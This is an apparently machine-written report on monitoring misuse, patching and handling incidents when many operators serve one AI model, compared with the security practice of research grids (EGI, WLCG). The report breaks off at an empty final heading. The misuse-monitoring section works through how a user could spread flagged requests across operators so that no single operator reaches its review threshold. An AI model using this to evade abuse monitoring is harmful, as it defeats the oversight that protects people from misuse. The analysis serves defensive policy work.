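# Misuse Monitoring, Patching and Incident Response When Many Independent Operators Serve One AI Model

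## How one model comes to have many operators, and what can break

A trained AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Any organisation with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model and answer people's requests with it. The developer, which trained the model, is therefore often only one of many organisations that run it. The others may be two or three big cloud companies, a few dozen smaller hosting firms, or private owners who rent out their computers over the internet. Each of these operators, also called inference providers or hosts, has its own staff, customers, contracts and records.

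Serving a model to the public takes work that has little to do with training it. Someone has to notice when customers use the model to write malware or commit fraud, install fixes when flaws turn up, and, when an attacker breaks in or the model does harm, stop it and tell the people affected. A model's only operator does all of this itself. When forty companies operate the same model, each looks after its own customers and machines, and it is often unclear whose job it is to oversee all forty.

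### From developer to end user

Suppose a small firm sells a tool that drafts letters for landlords. The firm is a deployer, meaning it builds its product on a model that somebody else runs. When a landlord types a question, the firm's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that set the tone and list things to refuse) and sends the whole text to a router. A router offers one interface to many operators and picks one for each request. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes OpenRouter, a large router, as a middleman that finds the cheapest or fastest operator, or one that meets whatever other criterion the customer has specified. That operator runs the model and sends the answer back through the router and the firm's software. Deployers can also skip the router and buy from an operator directly.

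The deployer knows the most about the landlord because it has the account, the conversation history and usually a payment card. It can rewrite the system prompt, close the account or switch to another model, but it cannot see what the operator does with the text afterwards. The landlord sees only the product and may not know which company's machines produced the answer.

The router has less information about the landlord but far more about everybody else. OpenRouter's enterprise terms list inputs, outputs, API calls (requests from a customer's software) and the IP addresses of the customer's authorised users among the data OpenRouter receives, and they define the customer's own customers as a separate party. The landlord's question reaches the router as another request from the letter-drafting firm. OpenRouter also keeps activity logs that customers cannot delete.

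A router can change only where it sends requests. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that, after researchers found prompts leaking from some operators, the company dropped three of them and removed 125 endpoints (each one operator's access point for one model) from its list of those that promise not to store prompts. It could not repair the operators' machines. In an earlier version of its privacy policy, kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas, OpenRouter said it neither controlled nor was responsible for how models handle a customer's text.

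The operator usually has the full text in readable form, because the model needs it, but may know the sender only as a router's account. The operator also decides nearly everything about how the model runs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that operators of one model differ in their safety wrappers, in the length of text they accept and in quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory and money.

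Requests can also pass through intermediaries that the deployer does not know about. Atlas Cloud, for example, resells models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest that draws on work by the security company Dragos, a routed request often passes through more than one forwarding layer before reaching the machine that runs the model, and every layer can see the complete prompt and answer.

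How much the developer can see depends on how the operator got the model. The developer can see everything on its own service, but it sees nothing of a downloaded copy unless an operator chooses to share information. The developer is best placed to retrain the model, though anyone with the weights can fine-tune it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, treats the fine-tuner as a separate role from the developer, the deployer and the end user, because further training can remove the safeguards inside a model. Filters that an operator runs outside the model can survive fine-tuning.

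The party that knows who the user is and the party that can best correct the model are at opposite ends of the chain, with two or more companies between them.

### Three ways a model spreads

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still have several operators serve it, by licensing the model to cloud companies that offer it to their own customers. In early September 2026, OpenRouter's front page showed requests for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 going to Anthropic itself, Google, or Amazon's Bedrock service. Cloud operators like these are few and large, and the developer can write duties into their contracts.

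Open-weight models spread further because anyone can download the weights and serve the model without dealing with the developer again. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) note in *Token Arena* that popular open models commonly have 20 or more operators. Li and colleagues, using data the measurement service AI Ping collected in the last quarter of 2025, found that 23 of the 29 operators it listed offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that 23 offered the later V3.1. Operators of the same model can offer different versions of it at different prices. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of 104 OpenRouter endpoints for 14 open models, found that prices for a single model differed by up to a factor of thirty. Some operators declared 16-bit weights, some declared 4-bit weights, and others did not state the precision.

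Open models also make up a substantial part of this market. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they handled 56% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that went through Vercel's AI Gateway, another router, in August 2026. The share across all AI use could be very different, because people who use a developer's own chatbot don't go through such a router.

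Some networks match customers with computers owned by strangers to both the customer and the model's developer. Gao and colleagues put Phala, io.net and Akash in this class. Such networks generally run open models, since a developer with secret weights has little reason to send them to a stranger's machine. The machine's owner has physical access to it and can read whatever passes through it, unless special hardware prevents this. The volumes are small so far. According to OpenRouter's *Providers* list on 1 May 2026, io.net, Phala and AkashML together handled about 4.9 billion tokens a day, while Google's Vertex service handled 374 billion.

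One router can send requests to all of these operators. The May list had 67 operators with labels for eight countries, including the United States, China, Singapore and Indonesia, though more than a dozen had no country label. By September OpenRouter was advertising more than 80 operators, more than 500 models and over 300 trillion tokens a month. OpenRouter (2026) describes itself as the largest marketplace of its kind, and announced in August that it was joining the payments company Stripe. In November Hugging Face, a public library where developers publish open weights, gave up its own router for language models and moved the requests to OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). A router of that size is one of the few places where anyone can see traffic to many operators at once.

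### Misuse monitoring, and a user whom nobody counts

To catch customers who break the rules, an operator needs a record of requests and answers. People cannot read them all, so it also needs classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspicious ones. It has to keep the records long enough for patterns to show. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. The operator also needs to link each request to a person so that it knows whom to suspend.

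Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen of them, including request tracing and output filters, are already based on technology that major providers sell. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and Ansari acknowledges limited coverage of open models outside the big platforms. The findings therefore give little basis for guessing what a hosting firm with a dozen staff does.

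Many operators also offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers once a request is finished. In OpenRouter's May list, 40 of the 67 operators carried this label. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reason to want it, since their files should not sit in another company's logs. But it also means that reviewers can't read the text they would need to investigate misuse. An operator can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through and count the flags, but a reviewer can't check whether those flags were correct without the text.

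Operators that keep careful records can still miss a user who spreads requests across several of them. Suppose four operators run the same model, and each opens a review when a user reaches 20 flagged requests in a week. A user who makes 8 at each has made 32 in total, but nobody opens a review because each operator counts only its own 8. The user could make as many as 19 at each, or 76 in total, without triggering a review. Under the same rule, a user could make 437 a week across the 23 operators that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

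Lowering every limit to 8 would catch this user, but reviewers would also have to investigate many novelists, students and security researchers who occasionally trigger a classifier for innocent reasons. Pooling the counts avoids that, but the operators then need a shared identifier, and a person can open four accounts with four email addresses. A router could add up the counts if all 32 requests came through one account there and the router either ran a classifier or received the operators' flags.

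Deployers can cause the opposite error. If 25 users of the letter-drafting tool each make one flagged request, the operator sees 25 flagged requests from a single customer. The operator may then cut off the whole firm, even though no individual user has done much wrong.

### Patching

A fix may be needed in the weights, the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the serving software. To fix the weights, the developer retrains the model and issues a new file. An operator or deployer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes. Safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers, are usually separate, smaller models. They are not included in the main model's file, so an operator has to obtain and install them as well. The serving software loads the weights and distributes requests among the machines. Like any other program, it has security holes, and the fixes for them often come from a software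 project with no tie to the model's developer.

The developer of a licensed closed model can arrange most of this with two or three partners. Each operator of an open model decides for itself, and may have reasons to keep an older version. Li and colleagues saw older versions of open models still in use after newer ones had come out, and suggest that customers are slow to switch once they have tested a version and tuned their products to it. This shows that a new release does not end use of the old one, though it does not prove that anybody was running a model with a known flaw.

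How much one unpatched operator matters depends on the flaw. If the flaw lets intruders into the operator's servers, only that operator's customers are at risk. If it lets people trick the model into helping with something dangerous, anyone who wants that help needs only one operator where the trick still works, so patching 22 of 23 operators does little to stop them.

### Incident response

Incident response starts after something has gone wrong, such as an intruder getting into the servers or someone stealing a customer's key. Somebody has to detect the problem and contain it by taking a machine offline or cancelling the key. They then have to notify the people affected, so that those people can protect themselves, and report the incident to whatever authority the law requires.

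If a thief copies prompts from an operator's servers, including the landlord's, the operator can fix the vulnerability but can't warn the landlord directly, because it knows only which router account sent the request. The router knows which deployer sent it, and the deployer knows the landlord, so the warning has to pass through both. It stops at the first company that kept no record of who sent what, or that would rather not pass on bad news. Reporting the theft is a separate difficulty, because the operator, router, deployer and developer may be in four countries, and each may think the duty belongs to another.

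### Why compare this with research grids

Scientists have worked with a similar arrangement for two decades. A research grid is a federation of independently managed computing centres, called sites, that accept work from shared groups of users, called virtual organisations. A physics experiment, for example, registers its own members, who may work at universities all over the world, and sends their computing jobs to many sites. A site therefore runs programs for people it has never met, much as a host answers requests passed on by a router. EGI, one such federation, had almost 300 data centres and cloud providers across Europe and beyond in 2017. They follow common policies, including rules on records and on cutting off users, but keep what EGI calls their "operational autonomy". A joint computer security incident response team (CSIRT), with members from national computing bodies and the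 particle physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the defence, and EGI notes that incidents often span several organisations and borders. A widely hosted AI model is hard to monitor because it too has self-governing sites, many jurisdictions and users who appear in several places at once.

The comparison with EGI is imperfect. EGI's infrastructure is publicly funded, and an institution or experiment generally vouches for its users, whereas an AI host competes on price with twenty others that sell the same model and may know nothing about a customer beyond a payment. A grid can also suspend a site that ignores the rules, but nobody can suspend a host that has downloaded the weights. A router can stop sending it customers, but the host can still serve anyone who comes to it directly.

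## Research grids: who keeps the records and who can cut a user off

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) stores and analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, each form a virtual organisation and send work to WLCG sites in dozens of countries. Many of these sites also belong to another grid, EGI, which shares its main security policies with WLCG.

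### A short rulebook for independent sites

WLCG's *Security Contacts* page lists the policies its Management Board has approved and groups them by who must follow them. A top-level security policy covers everyone. Sites also follow rules for operating a service, users accept an acceptable-use policy, and virtual organisations follow rules for registering members. EGI's list, on a page by Baptiste Grenier, had 14 policies in August 2024, including a glossary.

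The top-level policy is only a few pages long because it leaves most decisions to the sites. The November 2016 draft of EGI's *e-Infrastructure Security Policy*, which EGI finalised in February 2017, lets each site keep its local rules but adds a few duties. Each site must name a security contact who can work with others during an incident and act quickly. It must also keep certain records and either accept or reduce the risk of opening its network to the grid. Physical security remains a local matter. If a shared rule conflicts with a site's legal or contractual obligations, EGI's Security Officer can authorise a written exception, normally with a time limit.

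The Security Officer can also require participants to do whatever is needed to contain an incident. If a site breaks the policy, the grid may stop recognising its services until the site shows that it complies again. A virtual organisation or individual user that breaks the policy may lose access to the grid, and the user's home institution may also be told.

EGI's *Service Operations Security Policy* (2011) applies to anyone who runs a service on the grid. The 13-point security baseline of the European Open Science Cloud, a programme that connects research services across Europe, is based on rules of this type and gives a good idea of their content (EOSC (2021)). Providers must install security updates, help to resolve incidents and take part in drills. They must tell users when they restrict access, and report their own breaches of the baseline. They also agree not to hold one another liable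 for losses beyond what the law or a contract requires. A provider whose service depends on other companies' components must get those companies to accept the baseline too, so that investigators can follow an incident through every layer.

Users accept their own set of rules when they register. EGI's *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* (2020) requires services to show them the text and record that they agreed. They may use the machines only for the purposes of their virtual organisation, and EGI's *VO Policies* makes them responsible for everything done with their credentials, even by somebody else. Sites and the bodies that grant access may each suspend a user "within their domain of authority", according to a clause quoted in Gabriel's *Organizing Operational Security in evolving distributed IT-Infrastructures* (2016). A site can therefore shut a user out of its own machines at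 once, but not out of those at other sites.

Grids in other parts of the world have their own policies and could not simply adopt EGI's. Groep, Kaila and colleagues (2013) describe how security officers from seven infrastructures, including EGI, WLCG and the American grid OSG, began writing a common framework called Security for Collaborating Infrastructures (SCI). It sets out what each grid's policies should cover on operational security, incident response, traceability and participants' responsibilities, so that grids with different rules can still trust one another. WISE's *SCI v2 How-to*, a draft guide to the second version, has separate headings for the duties of "collections of users", such as virtual organisations. These groups have to register and identify their members, log membership changes and take responsibility for what members do.

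### What the records must show

EGI's traceability policy, which Gabriel also quotes, requires records detailed enough to show who did what, where and when in any incident. At a minimum, each service must record the time and the user's digital identity whenever a user connects, proves their identity, receives permission to do something or disconnects.

CERN's 2006 *Grid Log Retention Guidelines* turned an early version of this requirement into a list of fields. For each job (one program that a user sends to run), a site should record the user's identity, the machine the job came from, the machine that accepted it, the time, the program's name and settings, and any other machines the job exchanged files with. An administrator could then look up where a certain user's last five jobs ran, or when that user first appeared at the site and what they did. Under the guidelines, sites should also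 gather the logs from all their machines on one central server, where copies survive if an intruder takes over a machine and deletes its logs.

None of these fields contains the physicist's data or results. An AI host could keep similar records of who called which model and when, while deleting every prompt, as zero data retention requires. Those records might be enough to trace a stolen key, but not to judge whether a customer was writing malware.

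CERN's guidelines set the minimum storage period for logs at 90 days, and the minimum was the same when Gabriel (2014) summarised the policy for EGI's cloud sites. The Open Science Cloud's baseline doubled it to 180 days, and a May 2024 copy from EOSC has the same figure. The extra time matters when a theft goes unnoticed. If a thief uses a stolen credential on 1 January and the owner notices on 1 May, a site that keeps logs for 90 days has already deleted the entries from 1 January. Providers must also keep their logs for 180 days after they retire a service, so that shutting down a machine doesn't destroy the evidence. The agenda for an October 2024 meeting of security teams listed EGI's own traceability policy for review (EGI, 2024).

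A log that names users contains personal data. EGI's data-protection policy at first covered only accounting records, which show how much computing each user consumed. Kelsey (2015) argued that it should cover every kind of log, including those security staff use, and that users should know about this. The wider policy followed in February 2017. Kelsey (2016), in *Policy on the Processing of Personal Data*, describes its aim as making sure that everyone in the infrastructure handles data fairly and lawfully.

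Under the Open Science Cloud's baseline, providers may use personal data only for administration, operations, accounting, monitoring or security. EGI's privacy notice for its operations portal is stricter about sharing. It lets personal data go to authorised participants in other research infrastructures only as far as incident response needs it, and only where it is likely to help investigate suspected misuse. Transfers out of the European Economic Area must also meet the conditions of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. A site can therefore answer when another site's security team asks a specific question about a suspect, but it has no general permission to publish its logs or let others browse them.

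### How a suspension reaches the sites

In 2010 a site could not count on the rest of the grid to block a stolen credential. *Argus overview* (2010), a set of slides from EGI's predecessor project, EGEE, reports that administrators had to set permissions separately for each service at their site, and that many did not know how to ban a user. There was no grid-wide ban list. The slides present Argus as the remedy, a program that decides which users to admit for all of a site's services.

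A shared list needs a name that refers to the same person at every site. For most of the grids' history, digital certificates provided one. An approved authority checks who the user is and signs a certificate containing a "distinguished name", a line of text that is the same at every site and typically includes the person's name and institution. One person could open four accounts with AI hosts by using four email addresses, but the extra addresses would be of little use here. Some people can, however, obtain certificates from more than one authority.

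An emergency suspension begins when a security team learns that someone has stolen or misused a credential. In 2013, only three people could add entries to the central list, two from EGI's security team and one from WLCG, according to EGI's *Editorial Access/Management/Maintenance of the suspension list content* (2013). OSG was to use the same list. The list can include machines and services as well as people. In *Emergency Suspension List* (2016), Vincent Brillault, who worked at CERN and in EGI's security team, stressed that the list was only for security incidents, so a physicist who had merely used too much computing time did not belong on it.

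The name goes onto an Argus server at CERN. Each country's grid organisation runs its own server, which copies the list from CERN, and the sites in that country copy it from there. A site's computers check each user with the local Argus server, which refuses anyone on the list. Small sites can use the national server directly. Sites without Argus download the list and load it into whatever access controls they have. When the security team removes a name, the removal spreads the same way. Liverpool's physics site connected its server in February 2014, after a requirement "came down from above", according to NorthGrid's *Central Argus Banning at Liverpool* (2014).

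To test the chain, the server at CERN suspends a new dummy name every day, and EGI checks whether that name has reached the national servers (Grenier, May 2022). In the results Brillault showed in February 2016, EGI could confirm that the list had arrived on only one of 30 national servers. Another 21 gave warnings because of permission problems, and eight did not respond. A server that denied access to EGI's monitor may still have passed the list to its sites, so the 29 failed checks do not mean 29 failed suspensions.

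EGI knew even less about the sites themselves. Their Argus servers should not be reachable from the internet, so EGI could not inspect them from outside. The security team considered sending test jobs under suspended names to see which sites would run them, but had not yet set this up in 2022.

Besides using the central list, a site can block users itself, from one service or all of them, or shut out an entire virtual organisation. In advice to sites from February 2023, Grenier recommends that the virtual organisation do the blocking where possible, since it knows the user best. Its decision also takes effect at every site where it works. Each site's own machines enforce central suspensions, so an administrator could in practice not apply the central list. The site would then risk being suspended, which is also EGI's penalty for sites that fail to fix critical flaws.

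### Pilot jobs and the missing name

All of this assumes that the site can see whose job it is running, but the large experiments had begun to submit work in a way that hid this. The experiment sends the site a small program called a pilot job, under the experiment's own credential, instead of sending a physicist's program directly. When the pilot starts, it fetches a physicist's program from the experiment's central queue and runs it, and it may then do the same for another physicist. The experiment can decide at the last moment whose work should go first, but the site's log shows only the experiment.

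Bockelman (2017) names two problems with this arrangement. One is traceability, because the site needs help to find out who is using its machines. The other is isolation, or keeping the physicist's program away from the pilot. If both run under the same local account, a malicious program can read the pilot's credential or interfere with the next user's work. The slides of *The Chain of Trust* (2006) had already warned that sites knew "very little" about what happened inside the virtual organisations and needed a way to disable harmful jobs without stopping legitimate ones.

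WLCG's first answer was to make individual users identifiable to sites again. *Pilot Jobs + glexec* (Gordon, 2008) presented a rule that sites had to accept pilot jobs, but each job had to switch to its real user's identity before it ran. The only candidate for making the switch was a program called gLExec. The pilot passed gLExec a copy of the physicist's credential. gLExec then checked with the site whether that person was allowed in, recorded the name and started the program under a separate local account. A site could then ban one physicist without blocking the rest of the experiment.

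Five years later the software was still not installed at every site. According to WLCG's *gLExec Deployment Tracking*, the Management Board decided in May 2013 that all sites, spread across more than 30 countries, should install it even though some experiments were not ready to use it. In February 2016 the board heard a new plan to keep gLExec running where people already used it, but to put no more effort into installing it elsewhere.

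In *Developing the Traceability Model to meet the Requirements*, Collier, Brillault and Bockelmann report that gLExec was complicated to install and run, and that few experiments adopted it. Switching accounts in the middle of a job could also confuse the software that manages a site's machines. The design itself was flawed because the site relied on the experiment's pilot to hand over the right physicist's credential and could not tell whether it matched the program that followed, so even with gLExec the site was trusting the experiment to identify the user.

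A WLCG working group that first met in May 2016 therefore proposed to rely openly on the experiments' records. The site would record which virtual organisation used each part of each machine at any time, and the virtual organisation would record which user that was. Containers, a standard way to separate programs running on the same machine, would provide isolation. *Traceability & Isolation WG* (Brillault, 2017) reported that by March 2017 the American grid had already run a million jobs in containers at about 15 sites.

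Suppose a program at a site starts to attack an outside web server at 14:05. The site's log shows that a pilot from the CMS experiment was using that part of the machine. The site sends CMS the machine's name and the time, and CMS looks up whose program the pilot was running and suspends that person everywhere. According to Brillault (2017, *Traceability Model & Pilot workflow*), the site can also suspend the pilot in a serious case if CMS takes too long. Suspending the pilot stops the attack but also stops CMS's other users at that site.

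An AI host that sees only a router's account is in much the same position as this site. If AI companies divided the records in the same way, the router would have to keep a record of which customer sent each request for at least as long as the host keeps its own log, and have someone available to answer the host's questions. Even then, the router could often identify only a deployer, whereas CMS can identify each physicist.

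The experiments already logged their jobs to find technical faults. Collier and colleagues reported that these logs held enough information to find the user behind an incident, though searching them took time and effort. That was the experiments' own assessment, and later exercises were less reassuring. *Traceability Update* (Brillault, 2019) listed wrong contact details, missing procedures, and logs that a virtual organisation had deleted too early. Some sites did not know how to investigate a malicious job. In another exercise, between EGI and OSG, neither the sites nor the virtual organisation managed to identify the malicious jobs.

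WLCG's management had approved the new division of work by then, but the experiments moved at different speeds. In WLCG's *Recommendations implementation update*, from about 2020, CMS reported that it met all the requirements. ALICE was waiting for new software. ATLAS ran each physicist's program in a container, but the program still carried the pilot's credential. ATLAS had also tried giving each user a separate pilot but dropped the idea because it slowed job submission. LHCb had no definite plan because its developers were busy with other work.

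### Tokens, and the end of the central list

The grids have since begun to replace certificates with tokens, short pieces of signed text that let the holder do particular things for a limited time. Doidge (2024) compares the two in *Early recommendations from the Token Trust and Traceability WG*. The temporary credentials that users made from their certificates lasted between half a day and eight days and gave access to everything the user could reach. A token can grant much less access, and the sample in Doidge's slides is valid for one hour, so a stolen token is less useful. But if a site checks tokens without contacting the issuer, the service that signed them, nobody can cancel one before it expires. A token may also identify the user only by a code. The site then has to contact the issuer to identify the person, and the issuer becomes the main place to ban them.

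This made it harder to justify the Argus servers. At a June meeting, members of the Token Trust and Traceability WG recalled that Argus had never worked well with pilot jobs, because a ban blocked the whole virtual organisation (minutes in *TTT meeting*, 2024). They added that incidents were rare and that Argus had been "overkill". The group accepted that central banning would not return in its old form, although British sites already missed it. CERN announced in July that it was giving up its server, and Moore (2024) told sites that the British one would close on 2 December.

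The group expected issuers to take over but did not know whether issuers would tell one another about problem users. If they don't, a user banned by one issuer could still get tokens from another, much as a customer cut off by one AI host can go to another.

Sites can still respond, but only crudely. According to the minutes of the Token Traceability WG's first meeting, apparently held in 2023, one member said that banning the whole virtual organisation was the only recourse when something went wrong, and that the grids had been lucky to have so few incidents. Putting each user's name into the jobs would have required very large changes. The undated *Notes traceability and suspension* similarly say that pilot jobs force sites into "wide blocking", and recommend blocking first and investigating afterwards.

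By June 2026 the working group had scored eleven risks of the new system, multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from one to five (Doidge, 2026, *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment*). Gaps in the logs and abuse of pilot jobs each scored 6 out of 25. Badly protected data and two forms of misuse by privileged users each scored 12. The scores are the members' judgements, settled over 17 meetings, not counts of actual incidents. The group's next task was a policy on trust.

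### Why anybody complied

Grid operators knew who their users were. Everyone who uses WLCG has a CERN account, according to *WLCG transition from X.509 to tokens* (2023), and CERN has confirmed their identity. The system regularly checks accounts against CERN's personnel records and blocks people who no longer belong to an experiment. A physicist who lost access could not sign up again under a new name with a prepaid card, and misuse could also damage their career.

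Public funding also removed a conflict of interest that AI hosts face, because a grid site could ban a user without losing a paying customer. The European Union partly funded EGI-Engage, the project behind much of the security work in these years.

Sites also stood to lose services and users if they were suspended. In 2022, EGI prepared to suspend two Russian institutes, ITEP and IHEP, because of European sanctions, and EGI (2022) set out the consequences. Virtual organisations would no longer find the institutes' machines through the grid's directories. EGI would stop accepting the institutes' accounting data and monitoring their security, and the institutes would have to be certified again to return. Their computers would keep working, but the physicists who used them through the grid would send their jobs elsewhere.

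The sites had much less power over the large experiments. A site could stop one careless physicist by banning ATLAS, but that would also turn away all the other ATLAS users it was there to serve. Persuasion did not always work either. When Brillault asked the virtual organisations in 2019 about progress on their new duties, none had replied by the time he reported to WLCG that December.

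## Research grids: getting hundreds of sites to install a fix

EGI cannot install software on its sites' machines, because it does not own them. It can tell administrators which fix they need, check whether they have installed it, and suspend sites that haven't. EGEE, its predecessor, found that telling administrators was not enough. *A Race for Security* (Procházka, Kouřil and colleagues, 2011) describes how EGEE dealt with two incidents involving a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most grid machines. The security team wrote to every site demanding an update, but two weeks later only a couple had installed it. The team then gave sites seven days to fix any critical flaw and warned that it might suspend those that took longer.

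When a similar flaw appeared later, the sites needed 14 days to update all their worker nodes, the machines that run users' jobs. This was twice the seven days allowed but much faster than before. By 2011 most worker nodes had the fix within seven days. The deadline, the threat and clearer instructions were introduced at the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped most.

A threat could not remove every cause of delay. In EGEE's experience, some warnings got lost because nobody had settled who was responsible for what. Some administrators updated only part of their machines, or forgot to restart them. Others tried a published attack, saw it fail and wrongly concluded that they were safe. Sometimes a hardware maker had not yet supplied a driver that worked with the new kernel.

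Kernel flaws are especially worrying for grids because so many people can run programs on the same machines. A thief who steals a physicist's password can at first do only what the physicist could do, but a "local privilege escalation" flaw in the kernel lets the thief take over the whole machine. Nixon (2012), in *Operational Security in EGI*, attributed a large majority of the grid's incidents to stolen or weak login credentials. EGI had no power to make sites adopt stronger logins, so it pressed them to install patches, partly to limit what an intruder could do after logging in.

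### Rating the risk to the grid

Anyone can report a flaw by email to EGI's Software Vulnerability Group (SVG). If the flaw is not yet public, the group contacts the software's developers and investigates it with them. A risk assessment team then decides whether the flaw matters to EGI and rates it critical, high, moderate or low.

The same flaw can be more dangerous on a grid than on an office computer. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail and a working attack. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) rated it high for the EU institutions. A day later, EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) rated it critical for the grid. EGI SVG had changed the "scope" element of the standard severity score because an attacker on a grid could do damage beyond the flawed component. Procházka and colleagues had found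 the same problem with ratings from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, which they thought suited desktop computers better. Under those ratings, a minor browser flaw could score well above one that gave a user full control of a shared machine.

A local rating can also spare sites unnecessary work. For another kernel flaw in 2026, the only protection besides a patch was to shut out ordinary users. EGI SVG (2026) did not yet advise this, because the published attack failed on one widely used family of kernels and Red Hat considered the flaw hard to exploit.

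For flaws with the three lower ratings, EGI sets target dates for fixing the software: six weeks for high, four months for moderate and one year for low. These dates apply to developers rather than sites, and only to software written by EGI's members and partners. If the developers miss the date, SVG normally publishes an advisory so that sites can protect themselves. Critical flaws have no fixed target date, but SVG gives them top priority and, according to Cornwall (2019), aims to resolve them within a day.

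### Seven days, then three more

Once a fix or a workaround exists for a critical flaw, EGI's security team (the CSIRT) or SVG sends an advisory to every site. Under EGI's current procedure, SEC03, each site then has seven calendar days to update the software or apply the workaround. Meanwhile, the security team adjusts its monitoring to detect machines that still have the flaw.

After the deadline, the officer on duty opens a ticket for each late site and also sends it to the security officer of that site's national grid, who is supposed to chase sites that don't respond. The site then has three working days to fix the problem and reply. If it doesn't, the officer marks it "Suspended" in EGI's central database, and the site has to apply for certification again to return. A site that ignores every message is therefore not suspended until at least ten days after the advisory, or twelve if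 a weekend interrupts the three working days.

An earlier version of the procedure, *EGI-CSIRT Critical Vulnerability Handling Procedure* (Ma, 2011), put more of the warnings before the deadline. Sites that had not yet installed the fix got a ticket three days before the deadline and a final warning 24 hours before. A site where an old flaw reappeared had only 48 hours to remove it. Senior management could veto any suspension. Ma stressed that the goal was better security, not suspending sites.

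EGI's staff still take this approach. EGI tells them that sites "showing good intention" usually escape a penalty even if they fall behind the official timetable. Staff send reminders, ask about progress and check whether a proposed workaround matches one in the advisory. They mainly suspend sites that don't reply or never find a solution.

The most detailed results come from late 2015, when EGI was dealing with a critical flaw in libnss, a library that programs use for encrypted connections. From 30 October to 17 December, EGI (2015) counted 103 new cases and four in which the flaw had come back. Most sites fixed it within a few days. EGI suspended nine sites, or about one for every twelve cases, though its list names only eight, in Italy, Israel, Poland, India, Malaysia and Brazil.

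Some of the late sites may not have known they needed to act, because EGI's ticketing software at first failed to send tickets to the intended recipients. The team was also asking for ideas about lost emails. The numbers had been much smaller earlier that year. The update *EGI-CSIRT* (Gabriel, 2015) reported nine sites with critical flaws in June and no suspensions. One of the flaws EGI was still trying to get fixed that month dated from 2010.

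### Checking machines from the outside

Administrators can wrongly believe that they have patched everything, so EGI also checks for itself. Several times a day, its monitoring system sends each site a small job, which the site runs like any other. The job lists the machine's installed software packages and running kernel version, and sends the list to a central server called Pakiti. Pakiti compares the list with published records of vulnerable versions and alerts the security team if it finds a critical flaw.

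The job needs no special rights, and the site doesn't have to install anything. When EGEE began collecting data from all its sites in late 2008, the first results showed that some applied security patches incorrectly or not at all. Pakiti later detected machines that had received a new kernel but restarted with the old one.

Package lists do not reveal every weakness, so EGI also sends test programs called probes. *EGI Security Monitoring* (Ma, Kouril and colleagues, 2012) lists several. One looks for files that any user could overwrite, another checks whether the site has an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, and a third tests whether the machine will load a kernel module with a known flaw. When a new flaw appears, the team can write a probe for it and quickly send the probe to every site. The results would be useful to an attacker, so the jobs that run the probes encrypt them, and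 each site's administrators can see only their own site's results.

The main weakness is that EGI sees only a sample of the machines. The site's scheduling software decides where each job runs, and Ma and colleagues found that the probes often landed on the same few worker nodes. Some sites had different packages, or even different operating systems, on different nodes. Storage servers and other services did not run these jobs, so the probes could not inspect them.

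In 2012 Pakiti received about 2,300 reports a day, or roughly seven for each of the 335 sites it covered. Suppose a site has 500 worker nodes and ten of them lack a patch. Seven random probes have a 13% chance of reaching at least one of the ten in a day, and a 63% chance over a week. If the probes keep going to the same few machines, they may never reach an unpatched node. An attacker who can send many jobs has better odds of reaching one.

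Sampling also makes it harder to tell when a site has fixed a flaw. If Pakiti stops reporting the flaw, the site may have installed the patch, or the latest probe may have run on a different machine. EGI's staff therefore ask the site to confirm, and may ask it to run the Pakiti program by hand on the machine where the flaw was found. Pakiti can also raise a false alarm when an administrator repairs a package locally without changing its version number, and it keeps flagging the package until somebody enters an exception.

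Nixon reported that EGI used to watch Pakiti for a while after an advisory and then stop. But vulnerable machines kept appearing, for example because a machine had been under repair when the administrator patched the others. EGI now looks for old flaws continuously.

AI hosts are harder to inspect this way. A host normally sends text to its customers and doesn't run customers' programs, so a customer or router can't get a list of the packages installed on the machine.

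### Meltdown and Spectre: a deadline withdrawn

The seven-day rule depends on a working fix being available. In January 2018 EGI faced Meltdown and Spectre, processor design flaws that could let one program read another's data. *Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities* (Cornwall, 2018) reviews SVG's response. SVG heard of the flaws on the morning of 3 January and warned sites that afternoon. The next day it sent an advisory with a seven-day deadline.

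Intel then withdrew some of its patches, and other suppliers revised their instructions. On 11 January, the day the deadline was due to expire, SVG removed it and sent sites to a wiki page where members were collecting the latest information. It did not set a new deadline until 23 January.

Updated kernels dealt with Meltdown and the first variant of Spectre. The second variant also needed new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and Intel had reported that its version made machines unstable. EGI SVG's *'CRITICAL' risk processor vulnerabilities* (2018) told sites to install the new kernels and restart by 30 January, 26 days after the first advisory. For the second variant, it only asked them to watch for updates from their suppliers.

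Cornwall concluded that the group might have been able to keep the original deadline by limiting it to the kernels. Some members had hoped the situation would soon become clearer, and one thought 12 days was too long. The CSIRT also wanted to test that it could detect the new kernels from outside before setting another deadline. Cornwall counted the quick first warning and the wiki among the successes. The flood of emails was a failure because it buried the useful information. For flaws with a lot of changing public information, Cornwall suggested keeping that information on a wiki and sending a new advisory only when sites had to do something different or meet a new deadline.

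### Ten critical kernel flaws in twelve weeks

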